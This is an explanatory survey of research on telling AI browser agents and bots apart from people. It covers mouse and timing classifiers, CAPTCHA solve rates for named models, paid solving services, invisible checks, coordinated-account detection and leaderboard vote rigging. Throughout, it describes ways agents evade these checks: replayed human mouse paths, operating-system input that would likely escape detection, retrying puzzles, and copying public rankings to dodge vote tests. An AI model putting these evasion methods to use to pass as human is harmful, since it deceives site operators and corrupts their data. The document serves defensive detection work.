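Both features come from Playwright. A physical mouse sends a stream of positions as it moves, its button stays down for a varying time, and its wheel sends its own events. Playwright's standard commands skip most of this. The researchers had also designed four features to capture a language model's pauses, but the classifier did not need them. They concluded that it was detecting the automation framework rather than the model's reasoning.

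The pauses may still contain information. The other features already identified every agent, so adding the pauses could not reduce errors further. Pauses could matter more with an agent whose clicks and mouse movements look human.

Missing events can also mislead a detector. Choudhary and colleagues counted a jump when the pointer moved more than 100 pixels in under 50 milliseconds shortly before a click. Every Claude session scored zero, although software was placing the pointer on its targets. Detecting a jump requires comparing two recorded positions, and these sessions contained too few positions to show one. A filter that treated zero as normal movement would let these agents through. The researchers avoided this by giving the classifier separate markers for missing data.

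The search also found a single feature that gave 100% recall on agents, but only because the classifier using it labelled every session as an agent. The test had equal numbers of humans, bots and agents, so two thirds of the classifier's alarms were wrong.

### What the pauses say about the model

Pauses are more useful for identifying which language model is controlling a browser. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up answers on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. All of them used the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and turns its choices into browser commands. A script recorded their clicks, keystrokes, scrolling and page changes, and the researchers computed 41 features from these records.

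The headline F1 of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of four sets of tasks. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. Random guessing would score about 7%, so the models clearly behaved differently from one another, but the classifier still made many mistakes.

Timing was the strongest signal. In an analysis of one set of Wikipedia tasks, the most important features included how much the time between events varied and how long the model took to make its first action. When the researchers added random delays between actions, a classifier trained on ordinary sessions became much less accurate. Retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, and it then relied more on other behavior, such as where the model clicked and how often it followed links.

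Lugoloobi and colleagues also gave four of the models a fixed shopping procedure to try to make them behave alike. The existing classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining raised it to 0.96.

The recovery in both experiments depended on labels showing which model had produced each altered session. The researchers had these labels because they had run the models themselves. A website doesn't have them for its visitors, but it can run agents on its own pages to collect labeled examples. Collecting all the sessions in the main study took about three days and cost $2,890 in model fees, and training the classifier took about three seconds. Noticing that agents have changed is harder, because a filter that misses the altered sessions will count them as human.

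Changing the harness had an even larger effect. In a test with six models, a classifier trained and tested on the same harness had an F1 of about 0.8. Training it on one harness and testing it on another lowered the score to between 0.10 and 0.21, roughly what guessing would achieve. Training on both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Changing the website also lowered scores. With all 14 models, a classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 30% on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 26% on Wikipedia. A model's apparent fingerprint depends on the harness, the website and the task as well as the model.

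The classifier again did poorly on short visits, with an average F1 of 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. It had even more trouble with unfamiliar models. The researchers left one model at a time out of training and tested whether the classifier could detect that the model's sessions came from something new. It usually did somewhat better than chance. But for Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was included in training, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

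More capable models weren't noticeably harder to identify. Over all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and F1 was only 0.14. Some individual results did differ in that direction, however. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly and had an F1 of 69%, while UI-TARS, a small model built for operating screens, answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 90%. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but these results don't suggest that better models are naturally harder to tell apart.

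The study included no human sessions, so it can't show whether pauses separate agents from people. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that another detector has already found the agents. Their method could help an online learner sort agent traffic, but it can't be used alone to tell whether an event came from a human.

### How good were the human comparisons?

Scores close to 100% depend as much on the people in the sample as on the agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, all undergraduates at one university, were a narrow group. The sample provides little evidence about older people or those who navigate by keyboard, use a screen reader or dictate their text.

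The same students probably also appeared in both the training and test data. Wang and colleagues describe an 80–20 split but don't mention keeping each student's recordings together. Each student supplied nearly ten recordings on average, so a random split would have put almost every student in both sets. The classifier could then have learned the habits of these 56 people and been tested on the same people. The gap between human and agent typing is so wide that this overlap probably didn't create the result, but it may have made the result look better. A better test would use only students whose recordings weren't in the training data.

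The test set was also small, at about 109 recordings (a fifth of 546). Even with a perfect score, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 2.7% (at 95% confidence, treating the recordings as independent).

Choudhary and colleagues had far more human sessions, over 14,000, but took them from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. Claude's sessions involved filling in forms, logging in and reading pages, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the CAPTCHA task instead of the person.

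The researchers checked for this by removing every feature linked to typing, scrolling or gaps between actions. The F1 for agents stayed at 1.000, so the difference in tasks wasn't the whole explanation. But the two sets of recordings came from different systems. The CAPTCHA dataset sampled the pointer at a fixed rate, by default 240 times a second, while the agent recordings logged browser events as they occurred. Some of the difference in mouse event rate could come from the recording method, and the researchers didn't remove that feature in their check.

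Wang and colleagues' comparison is stronger in this respect because the students and agents did the same tasks on nearly the same site. The comparison also showed the same basic difference in mouse movement, so Choudhary and colleagues' result is unlikely to be just a recording error.

Both studies treated each session as entirely human or entirely automated, but real sessions can be a mix. When an agent runs in its owner's browser, the owner may move the mouse while the agent works, or start a form and leave the agent to finish it. A single label for the session would then be wrong for some of its events.

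### Copied movement and other input methods

The agents in Wang and colleagues' test made no apparent effort to look human. Choudhary and colleagues tested a classifier on 1,274 additional sessions in which the agent imitated a person's movement or timing. Some sessions used generated mouse paths, and 524 replayed paths recorded from real people. The classifier detected all 1,274. The paths looked more human, but Playwright still delivered the final clicks and scrolling, so the unusual clicks and missing wheel events remained.

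*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026), a study in IEEE Access, compares several ways of catching generated and replayed mouse movement. A random forest caught all the generated movement. It also caught most attacks that replayed movements from a different website, because the tasks on the two sites differed in complexity. A simple check of whether the clicks made sense on the current page also worked against these replay attacks, but models trained without labelled examples struggled with them.

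A mouse movement replayed on the website where it was recorded is harder to spot because it fits the page. To catch these replays, the researchers compared each path with earlier ones using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two recordings in time to see whether they match. People don't make exactly the same movement twice, so a close match suggests a copy. But the method only helps if the site has kept the original movement, and it wouldn't detect an agent that generated a new path each time.

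Neither study establishes what happens when an agent avoids the usual browser controls. Playwright operates Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for controlling the browser from other software. Choudhary and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other tools that use this interface, but they tested only Playwright with one language model. They think agents that send input through the operating system would probably escape their detector, because the browser would process that input much as it does input from a real mouse.

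Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the problem isn't limited to one framework. Their agents included a browser extension and two complete browsers, and none produced a continuous mouse path. This is how these products worked in early 2026, when developers had little reason to make an agent move the mouse to a button along a curve.

### Behavioural detection on live websites

Few websites seem to use scripts that identify users by their typing or mouse movement. In *Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Bara, Tariq and Hengartner searched 20,000 of the most popular websites and found such scripts on between 0.31% and 0.50% of them, and more often on banks' login pages. Other scripts collect similar data to show designers how visitors use a page, so a site may already have useful recordings even if it doesn't use them to detect bots.

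A touch screen has no pointer path between taps, so a short-video app can't use one of the clearest differences that Wang and colleagues found. It can still record the timing of taps and the speed and shape of swipes. Bara and colleagues note that authentication systems already use swipes, but the agent studies described here tested websites rather than phone apps.

Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free bot controls. The classifier recognised all seven agents. Cloudflare's controls let most of them through, as in the honeysite test, and fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a bot that identifies itself, so the block probably didn't depend on its behaviour. The classifier had been trained on all seven agents and examined recorded sessions, whereas Cloudflare's controls had to act during the visit and mainly target known AI crawlers. The comparison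 therefore doesn't show that the classifier would work better as a product.

Cloudflare's separate system, Precursor, does use behaviour. This account relies only on the company's own description, *Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters. Cloudflare adds a script to a customer's pages to record mouse movement, typing rhythm, and when the page is visible or a text box is active. The script doesn't record which keys the visitor presses. It regularly sends the data to Cloudflare, where programs check whether the signals are consistent. For example, typing should occur only while a text box is active, and mouse activity should match the time the page was visible.

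Precursor gathers evidence over a whole session, and reloading the page doesn't clear it. Elmore and Wolters say that bots can look normal for a short time but have more trouble behaving like a person throughout a visit. This fits the research, in which classifiers improved as they saw more events. But Elmore and Wolters give no figures for recall or false positives, so we can't tell how well Precursor detects AI agents.

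Precursor also has limits as a training filter. It adjusts the bot score that Cloudflare gives a session, but customers don't receive the underlying behavioural signals, and Cloudflare doesn't link those signals to user accounts. A developer could still use the score to weight a session's events. They would need to record behaviour independently to compare an account's behaviour over several weeks, or to separate an owner's clicks from an agent's within one session. Customers can run Precursor in the background, which suits a learner that only needs a score, or have it challenge visitors who don't yet have a verified session.

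## Do CAPTCHAs and invisible checks still stop AI agents?

Ordinary CAPTCHAs no longer reliably stop capable AI agents, and paid solving services routinely get past them. Researchers have designed puzzles that still stop nearly every agent tested, but those puzzles also block some people. Invisible checks, which usually show no puzzle, are harder to judge because their results can depend more on a browser's history than on who or what is using it.

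### A test that machines should fail

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Luis von Ahn and colleagues introduced the idea in 2003, assuming that some problems are easy for people but too hard for programs. The first puzzles showed distorted text. Once software could read it, websites switched to grids of photographs and later to small logic games, such as rotating an object or matching icons. In 2024, researchers solved image-based CAPTCHAs with 100% accuracy, according to Rutgers University's *captcha guide*. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace these changes in puzzle type in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* and argue that the logic games have now failed too.

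Nobody has proved that any of these puzzles is hard for machines. Designers observe that current programs fail at them, but this holds only until better programs arrive. A benchmark score therefore means little without its date and the names of the models tested.

### What agents can solve, and since when

In Open CaptchaWorld, a May 2025 benchmark with 20 types of puzzle, the best AI agent solved 40.0% of the puzzles and people solved 93.3%. The same year, Teoh and colleagues built Halligan, a solver based on a model that reads images and text. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles. *CaptchaMind* (2026) still cites the 40% figure as evidence that CAPTCHAs are hard for agents, although its own specially trained solver passed 71.0% of a set of real-world puzzles.

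AI models could solve some of Open CaptchaWorld's puzzles within months of their release. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the models solved every puzzle that asked them to pick out an animal and 80% to 90% of the "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent can turn Bingo into a short series of steps and check each one. It reads the grid, lists the possible swaps, then clicks two cells.

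Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, looked for the puzzle types that AI models are less able to solve. They gave 378 puzzles of 18 types from the same collection to GPT-5.1 (with and without extended reasoning), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL. The models could reliably recognise an object or follow a path to its end, but they did badly at placing a dot precisely, clicking items in a given order and adding up dice. Their written reasoning was often correct, but they couldn't turn it into exact coordinates or an accurate count.

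*COGNITION* then used this finding to redesign the animal puzzle. The new version required precise positions and some unstated counting, and the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to 0%. All the models worked from saved images, so these results don't include the difficulty of operating a live page.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, did include it. They put eight models in charge of a simulated browser and gave them ten types of CAPTCHA, first on a clean page and then on one cluttered with irrelevant or misleading content. Five of the types also had harder versions. For eight types, the researchers added a process check, which accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks, drags and changes on the page fitted the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. These are the success rates of the five leading models:

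| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder versions | Eight types, answer only | Same eight, answer and process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

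The other three models (GLM-5V, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-Max) solved about 20% or less of the puzzles on the clean page. Even the best models' success rates varied greatly between puzzle types. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the sliders but only 56% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in order. The *COGNITION* study had also found that ordered clicking was hard for an earlier generation of models.

The process check lowered scores far more than clutter did. Opus 4.6 fell from 98% to 10% on sliders, and from 97% to zero on a puzzle that involves restoring scrambled tiles. It had found the right answers, but its record of actions did not satisfy the rules. But on a board puzzle, its score fell only from 63% to 60%.

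Some of the failures probably come from the software that carries out a model's clicks. A slider requires a continuous drag, and earlier studies found that agents' pointers tend to jump to their targets. New control software could therefore prevent many of the failures without any improvement in the model. Song and colleagues' main results cover only AI agents, so they don't show how many people the process check would reject. A person who drags a slider with a keyboard or an unusual input device might fail it.

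The newest models in these tests, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, already have successors, so their scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

### Puzzles designed against agents

The lowest scores come from the 27 puzzle types that Liu and colleagues designed to exploit agents' weaknesses. In one, the visitor counts circles that are visible only because they move against a noisy background. In another, the visitor identifies the top face of a die after it rolls along a path, and in others the visitor drags pieces to assemble a jigsaw. A program can generate new puzzles and their answers for 25 of the 27 types, so an attacker can't simply memorise the answers.

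Under the most demanding settings, GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% of the CAPTCHAs on the first try. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Qwen3-VL-Plus each solved about 1%. People solved 98.8%, in 31 seconds on average. Agents often looked at the right part of the page but then took the wrong action, such as pressing "Submit" on a jigsaw without moving a piece.

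The researchers kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%, so that model's low score partly reflects how the puzzles were selected. But the other models weren't used in the selection and did about as badly, which suggests a shared weakness.

The 98.8% solve rate for people is less certain because it came from participants with a computer-science background. Eight others, including two primary-school pupils and a person in their eighties, solved 85.2% of their puzzles overall, and the oldest participant solved 66.7%. A learner that trained only on people who passed first time would lose about one in seven sessions from a group like these eight, and might lose a larger share of older users' sessions. Some puzzles also need downloads of up to about 9 megabytes, which would be a nuisance on a slow phone connection.

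GPT-5.2 attempted 135 puzzles at a cost of $3,122, or about $23 each. It solved eight, so each success cost about $390. Liu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash on the full set of 519 puzzles for a listed $6.50, a little over one cent each. At its 3.2% success rate, each success cost about 40 cents. Their conclusion that attacking such puzzles would be ruinously expensive therefore doesn't hold for every model. An attacker who can retry freely has little reason to use GPT-5.2.

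A puzzle type can also stop working suddenly. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each type raised its overall score from 3.2% to 6.4%. Essentially all of the gain came from one type, in which the visitor has to click red dots as they appear. The model's score on that type rose from 15% to 100%, while the other 26 types showed no net improvement. A website that uses many types could withdraw the broken one if its operators noticed the failure.

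### Several tries change the odds

Websites usually allow more than one attempt because people make mistakes too. Suppose a solver passes each puzzle with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. It fails three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³, so its chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − p)³.

With p = 0.6, a solver gets through with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The table shows the same calculation for some of the results above.

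| Result used for p | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halligan on 2,600 puzzles | 60.7% | 93.9% | 99.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the process check | 45.0% | 83.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.2 on the *Next-Gen* puzzles | 5.9% | 16.7% | 45.6% |

A puzzle that stops half of all attempts gives hardly any protection unless the website limits retries. One that stops 94% still gives some protection after three tries, but not much after ten.

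*COGNITION* makes the same assumption of independent attempts, within a single type of puzzle. That assumption can fail across types. A solver might always succeed on six types out of ten and never on the other four, which also averages 60%. If the website picks a new type at random for each try, the solver's chance of passing within three tries is 93.6%. If the website keeps showing the type that the visitor has just failed, the chance stays at 60% however many tries it allows. But people benefit from retries too, so repeating a type would be hard on someone who can't do that particular puzzle.

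Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports how often three agents passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the grid of photographs, when they could retry. Roundtable sells bot detection, so it has an interest in showing that rival products fail. It told the agents to try up to five puzzles per trial, but they often tried more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. There were only 75 trials across the three agents, so the gap between Claude and Gemini means little.

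Success on individual puzzles was lower. Claude solved 47% of the fixed grids, 21% of those where new photographs replace the ones clicked, and none of those where an object spreads across several squares. GPT-5 did worst, partly because it reasoned for so long that puzzles timed out. It also kept selecting and unselecting the same squares.

### Paid solving services

Bot operators can buy puzzle solutions for between $0.10 and $5 per thousand, so they don't need an AI agent that can solve them. Some of the businesses selling solutions combine software with human workers. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these services and eight AI browser agents on web pages they had built and protected themselves. The services largely defeated the puzzle-based defences, including hCaptcha at both an easy and a hard setting, with a success rate of 100%.

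hCaptcha maintains that its puzzles still work. In a post from February 2026, hCaptcha (2026) says that they remain effective against bots and agents despite advances in AI, and that they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down, which reduces the total volume. This is the company's account of its own product. It could still be compatible with a 100% success rate for paid services, since an attacker can get through every time and yet send less traffic because each entry costs money and time.

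A cost of half a cent per session, though, does little to deter attacks on an online learner if one session can supply hundreds of ratings. The same cost deters them much more when the learner counts only one event for each check passed.

### Invisible checks look at the browser's past

Invisible checks are now more common than puzzles, at least on the pages researchers have studied. Ousat and colleagues inspected 350,174 landing pages of popular websites and found one of four major services on 35,786 of them. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of those, reCAPTCHA v2 for 25%, Cloudflare's Turnstile for 5% and hCaptcha for 3%. More websites use these services than the count shows, because websites often put them on sign-up and payment pages instead.

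reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score from 0 to 1. By default, it treats 0.5 or more as acceptable, and the website decides what to do about lower scores. The paid services that had beaten the puzzles passed it only 23% of the time on average. There is no puzzle to send to a worker, and the score depends on the session itself.

Ousat and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3's verdict depended strongly on whether the browser had an established account and a saved history, and less on how the visitor behaved. The check could reject an agent in one browser and pass it in another, even with the same language model. Turnstile was more sensitive to how the agent controlled the browser. These results come from the researchers' own test pages and may differ on a busy commercial website.

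A delegated agent working in its owner's browser may therefore get about the same score as its owner. Most agents in Fayolle and colleagues' honeysite test also passed reCAPTCHA v3. A person who has a new computer or regularly deletes cookies may even look less trustworthy than an agent in a browser with years of history.

Ousat and colleagues see a problem with invisible checks that better engineering won't easily remove. These checks have to rely on signals that ordinary people have without any effort, and attackers can acquire the same signals.

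A vendor's test reached a different conclusion. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* reports that three products it describes as using behaviour (Roundtable's own Proof of Human, reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha) did better against AI agents than Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, which it says rely mainly on the device and network. Roundtable designed the test and sells one of the products that did well, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. *Broken Gates* also makes its explanation for reCAPTCHA v3 doubtful. reCAPTCHA v3 may have done well because the test's browsers had no history, rather than because of how the agents moved.

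### Scoring how a visitor solves a task

If agents can find the right answers, a test can look at how they reach them. The process check in *HLL* did this with fixed rules about clicks and drags. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences between human and machine decisions. Its test, which Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* calls CogCAPTCHA30, has 30 tasks of at most a minute each, most of them from cognitive psychology. Three of the paper's four authors work at the company Proof of Human and also wrote Roundtable's reCAPTCHA test.

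In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards that carry different rewards and risks. The output is the player's result. The process includes how often the player returns to a deck after winning and how often they leave it after losing. In a CAPTCHA, the process includes the order in which someone clicks the squares.

The researchers compared 97 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier given only those results had an average AUC of 0.55 on the 13 tasks. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random person as more human than a random agent, so guessing scores 0.5. With the process measurements, the average rose to 0.88. On the other 17 tasks, the AUC was 0.80 with results alone and 0.87 with the process measurements.

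An AUC of 0.88 is useful, but the classifier would still rate the agent as more likely to be human than the person in about one pair out of eight. The classifiers that used typing and mouse movement did better in their own tests, though they usually had several minutes of behaviour to analyse.

The agents matched people on CogCAPTCHA30's photograph puzzles, including the type where an object spreads across several squares. In Roundtable's test, versions of the same three models had solved 0% to 2% of Google's puzzles of that type. The two tests used different pictures and browser-control software, which may explain the gap.

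Agents often did worse than people on tasks that involved movement, probably because they work from separate screenshots. Ten of the 27 *Next-Gen* types use animated images or other moving visuals, which may partly explain why agents find the set hard. Rmus and colleagues expect such gaps to shrink as models support video better.

The paper also tested models trained to act like people, using three tasks that can be written as text. A separate classifier, not trained on any data from these models, classified no more than 20% of the frontier agents' runs as human. It classified 44% of the runs from Centaur as human. Centaur is a language model that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human decisions from psychology experiments. When Rmus and colleagues trained models directly on the features that the classifier used, it classified 66% of their runs as human on average, and 90.5%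 in the best case.

The disguise worked less well when the test changed. The average fell to 39% when the classifier used other features of the same task, and to 20% when the task was new. Such a test should therefore stay effective longer if its operator keeps changing the tasks and doesn't reveal which features are scored. The 66% might also fall if the classifier could train on labelled examples of the imitators, as happened when researchers retrained the behavioural detectors.

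### Attention checks in surveys

Surveys use a simpler test called an attention check, which might tell respondents to choose "strongly disagree" for one item to show that they are reading the questions. In a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS*, Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed such checks almost every time.

Survey designers created attention checks to catch people who click through without reading. A language model reads every question, so it isn't surprising that AI agents pass. An online learner that collects ratings through a questionnaire could make its data worse by relying on these checks, because they would remove careless people while keeping the AI agents. There's still a reason to use them, since careless answers are bad data too, but they don't help determine whether a respondent is human.

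### What a pass proves about later events

A pass is evidence that something completed the test at that moment. With a paid solving service, a real person may have completed it and never see the website again. The CAPTCHA has then worked as designed, but a script generates every later event. Even the *Next-Gen* puzzles offer little protection against these services, since the 5.9% is for AI agents working alone, and a human worker could presumably solve the puzzles about as well as anyone else.

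A short calculation shows how much a pass can tell a learner. Suppose that 10% of arriving sessions are automated, that all of them use a service that never fails, and that people pass 93.3% of the time, as in Open CaptchaWorld. The automated share of the sessions that get in is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.933) ≈ 10.6%.

The CAPTCHA made the stream slightly worse because it stopped only people. With the *Next-Gen* pass rates of 5.9% for agents and 85.2% for people without a computer-science background, the automated share of sessions falls to about 0.8% after one try. But if each automated session produces ten times as many events as a human one, automated traffic still supplies about 7% of the events. These examples use rates from separate studies, and the rates in real streams will differ.

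Control of a session may also switch between a person and an agent after a check is passed. A learner can limit the damage by treating a pass as evidence mainly about events close to it in time and requiring another check later in the session. Repeated puzzles would annoy people who are rating videos or editing code. An invisible check can run again without interrupting anyone, but if its score depends mostly on the browser's history, the second result will probably match the first even if an agent has taken over.

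## How are bots found when each account looks human?

Investigators compare accounts with one another. An operator may get each of a thousand accounts past every check on its browser, mouse movement and CAPTCHA answers, but the accounts still have to carry out the operator's task, and they tend to do so at similar times, from shared machines or with the same payment card. For example, if three hundred accounts like the same five obscure videos in one morning, that is unlikely to be a coincidence, even though each account's likes would look normal on their own.

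Accounts that look independent but have one operator are called Sybil accounts. The first two methods described here were developed at Facebook in the early 2010s, long before AI agents, but they still matter because they look for accounts acting together, whether a person, a script or a language model makes the clicks.

### Why one operator's accounts act alike

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe SynchroTrap, a system that ran on Facebook and Instagram, in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. They attribute the coordination among malicious accounts to two economic limits. First, machines, IP addresses and staff cost money, and a rented or infected computer is available only part of the time, so an operator runs many accounts from a few machines in limited hours. Second, the customer sets a target and a deadline, such as a number of likes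 for one page within a week.

Both limits were visible in Facebook's data. Over one week, 450 accounts that posted spam photos advertising diet pills kept switching among a small set of IP addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses. On Instagram, accounts in a campaign of about 7,000 followed the same people in batches, with quiet periods in between.

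Bot operators can disguise shared machines more easily than a shared target. They can rent more IP addresses and give every account its own browser, but to promote a video directly, they still need many accounts to act on it.

### Five accounts, worked by hand

SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint object", which the bots' operator can't easily vary. The object is the IP address for a login and the liked page for a like. Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as one hour. That figure is invented, because Facebook keeps its settings secret.

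| Account | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Likes on other videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 11:05 | 14:10 | 1 |
| B | 9:20 | 11:50 | 14:30 | 1 |
| C | 9:40 | 12:30 | 15:20 | 1 |
| D | 9:30 | 19:00 | None | 2 |
| E | None | None | 14:15 | 3 |

No two accounts liked the same video in the last column. The similarity of two accounts is their matched likes as a share of all their likes, counting each match once:

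similarity = matches ÷ (likes by the first + likes by the second − matches).

A and B match on all three videos, so their similarity is 3 ÷ (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. B and C also score 0.6. A and C match only on video 1, because their other likes were more than an hour apart. Their score is 1 ÷ 7, or about 0.14. Neither D nor E scores more than 0.14 with any other account.

SynchroTrap then links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, here 0.5, and treats accounts joined by a chain of links as one group. A is linked to B and B to C, so all three form a group even though A and C have little in common. D and E remain on their own.

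Facebook ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts because it had found that almost every account in larger groups was malicious. It also cancelled only those actions that matched an action by every other account in the group. In the example, this rule removes five of the nine coordinated likes (A's first, C's first and all three of B's). This caution protected people whose accounts had been hijacked. A training filter doesn't lock anyone out, so it could reasonably drop all nine likes.

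### What the Facebook systems caught

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked random samples from each of the five activities SynchroTrap covered and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious. In the three activities that other Facebook systems also monitored, those systems had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. The checks don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many operators avoided detection by keeping their groups small or their accounts dissimilar.

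The comparisons took a few hours for each day's data and up to about 15 hours for a week's. A recommender that updates every few minutes would have trained on the likes by then.

CopyCatch, an earlier Facebook system, looks for a block of accounts that all liked the same pages, with the likes on each page close together in time. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, illustrate it with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week. Suppose an operator with 1,000 accounts wants to promote 100 pages. All the accounts can like the first four pages, but only 19 can like each of the other 96 without completing a block. That gives

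4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes,

out of a possible 100,000. The operator can then add fewer than about three likes a day to each page. A limit that strict would be intolerable for a single visitor, but it rarely affects people who aren't acting as a group.

The calculation assumes that the operator fills one page after another. Finding the best schedule is an unsolved problem in graph theory, so a different schedule might do better. Cao and colleagues prove an upper bound for SynchroTrap that covers any schedule, but it is far too loose to help. With one-hour windows over a week, it allows about 10⁴⁹ accounts to act on a single object. In practice, the protection comes from the extra resources and time the operator needs to spread actions out.

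Accounts in a coordinated group can belong to real people. When Beutel and colleagues had 22 randomly chosen CopyCatch groups checked by hand, all involved fraudulent likes, but only five came from fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions produced 13 groups, and the other four came from malware, stolen passwords and deception. Many of the accounts therefore had real owners, whose histories and genuine likes a learner would want to keep.

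### Votes that don't fit the crowd

Investigators can also compare the content of feedback, such as votes or written reviews. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, has each visitor choose the better of two anonymous answers to their question. The site recalculates its ranking from these votes, so fake votes can distort the ranking much as they would distort an online learner.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates a vote-rigging attack using records of 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker recognised the target model's answers 95% of the time and voted only after recognising one.

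| Target model | Change in rank | Votes cast | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Gemini already had about 20,000 votes, so an extra 3.5% was enough to put it first. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), making 10% of votes adversarial moved all three test models by more than four places. These figures cover only votes that get past a platform's defenses. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking at the time.

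The 2025 study also proposes a way to catch the voters by testing whether an account's votes are plausible for an ordinary user. The test multiplies the probabilities of all the account's votes to get a likelihood L, then computes

T = −2 ln L.

A higher T means a less likely set of votes. The site simulates many ordinary users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

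In a simplified example, users compare ten pairs of models, and 80% of users prefer the same model in each pair. A user who agrees with the majority eight times has a likelihood of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² and a T of about 10. One who agrees only four times has a T of about 21. Only about 0.6% of ordinary users would score that high, so the site flags the second account.

The test caught attackers who favoured their target and voted at random on other pairs, but attackers who followed the public ranking on those other pairs evaded it easily. The proposed defence is to publish a slightly wrong ranking. Attackers who copy it also copy its errors, which the site can test for. Adding more noise to the ranking catches more attackers but makes it less useful to everyone else.

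Even with no attackers, the test flags up to about 1% of users. These are honest people with unusual preferences, and a learner would then lose their votes.

Spreading the votes over many accounts weakens the test further. If each account could ask only 50 questions, the attack on Gemini's rank would need 900 accounts for 696 votes, less than one vote per account. A single vote is almost never improbable enough to flag, so the site would first have to group accounts by timing or infrastructure and then test each group's votes together.

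The simulated attacker also asked roughly 65 questions per vote, which is suspicious, but an attack doesn't require that pattern. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulation that "omnipresent" strategies, which also use votes on other models, raised the target's rank more than voting only on the target.

### Coordinated accounts at Anthropic

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. The purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

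That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The prompts also looked harmless individually. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

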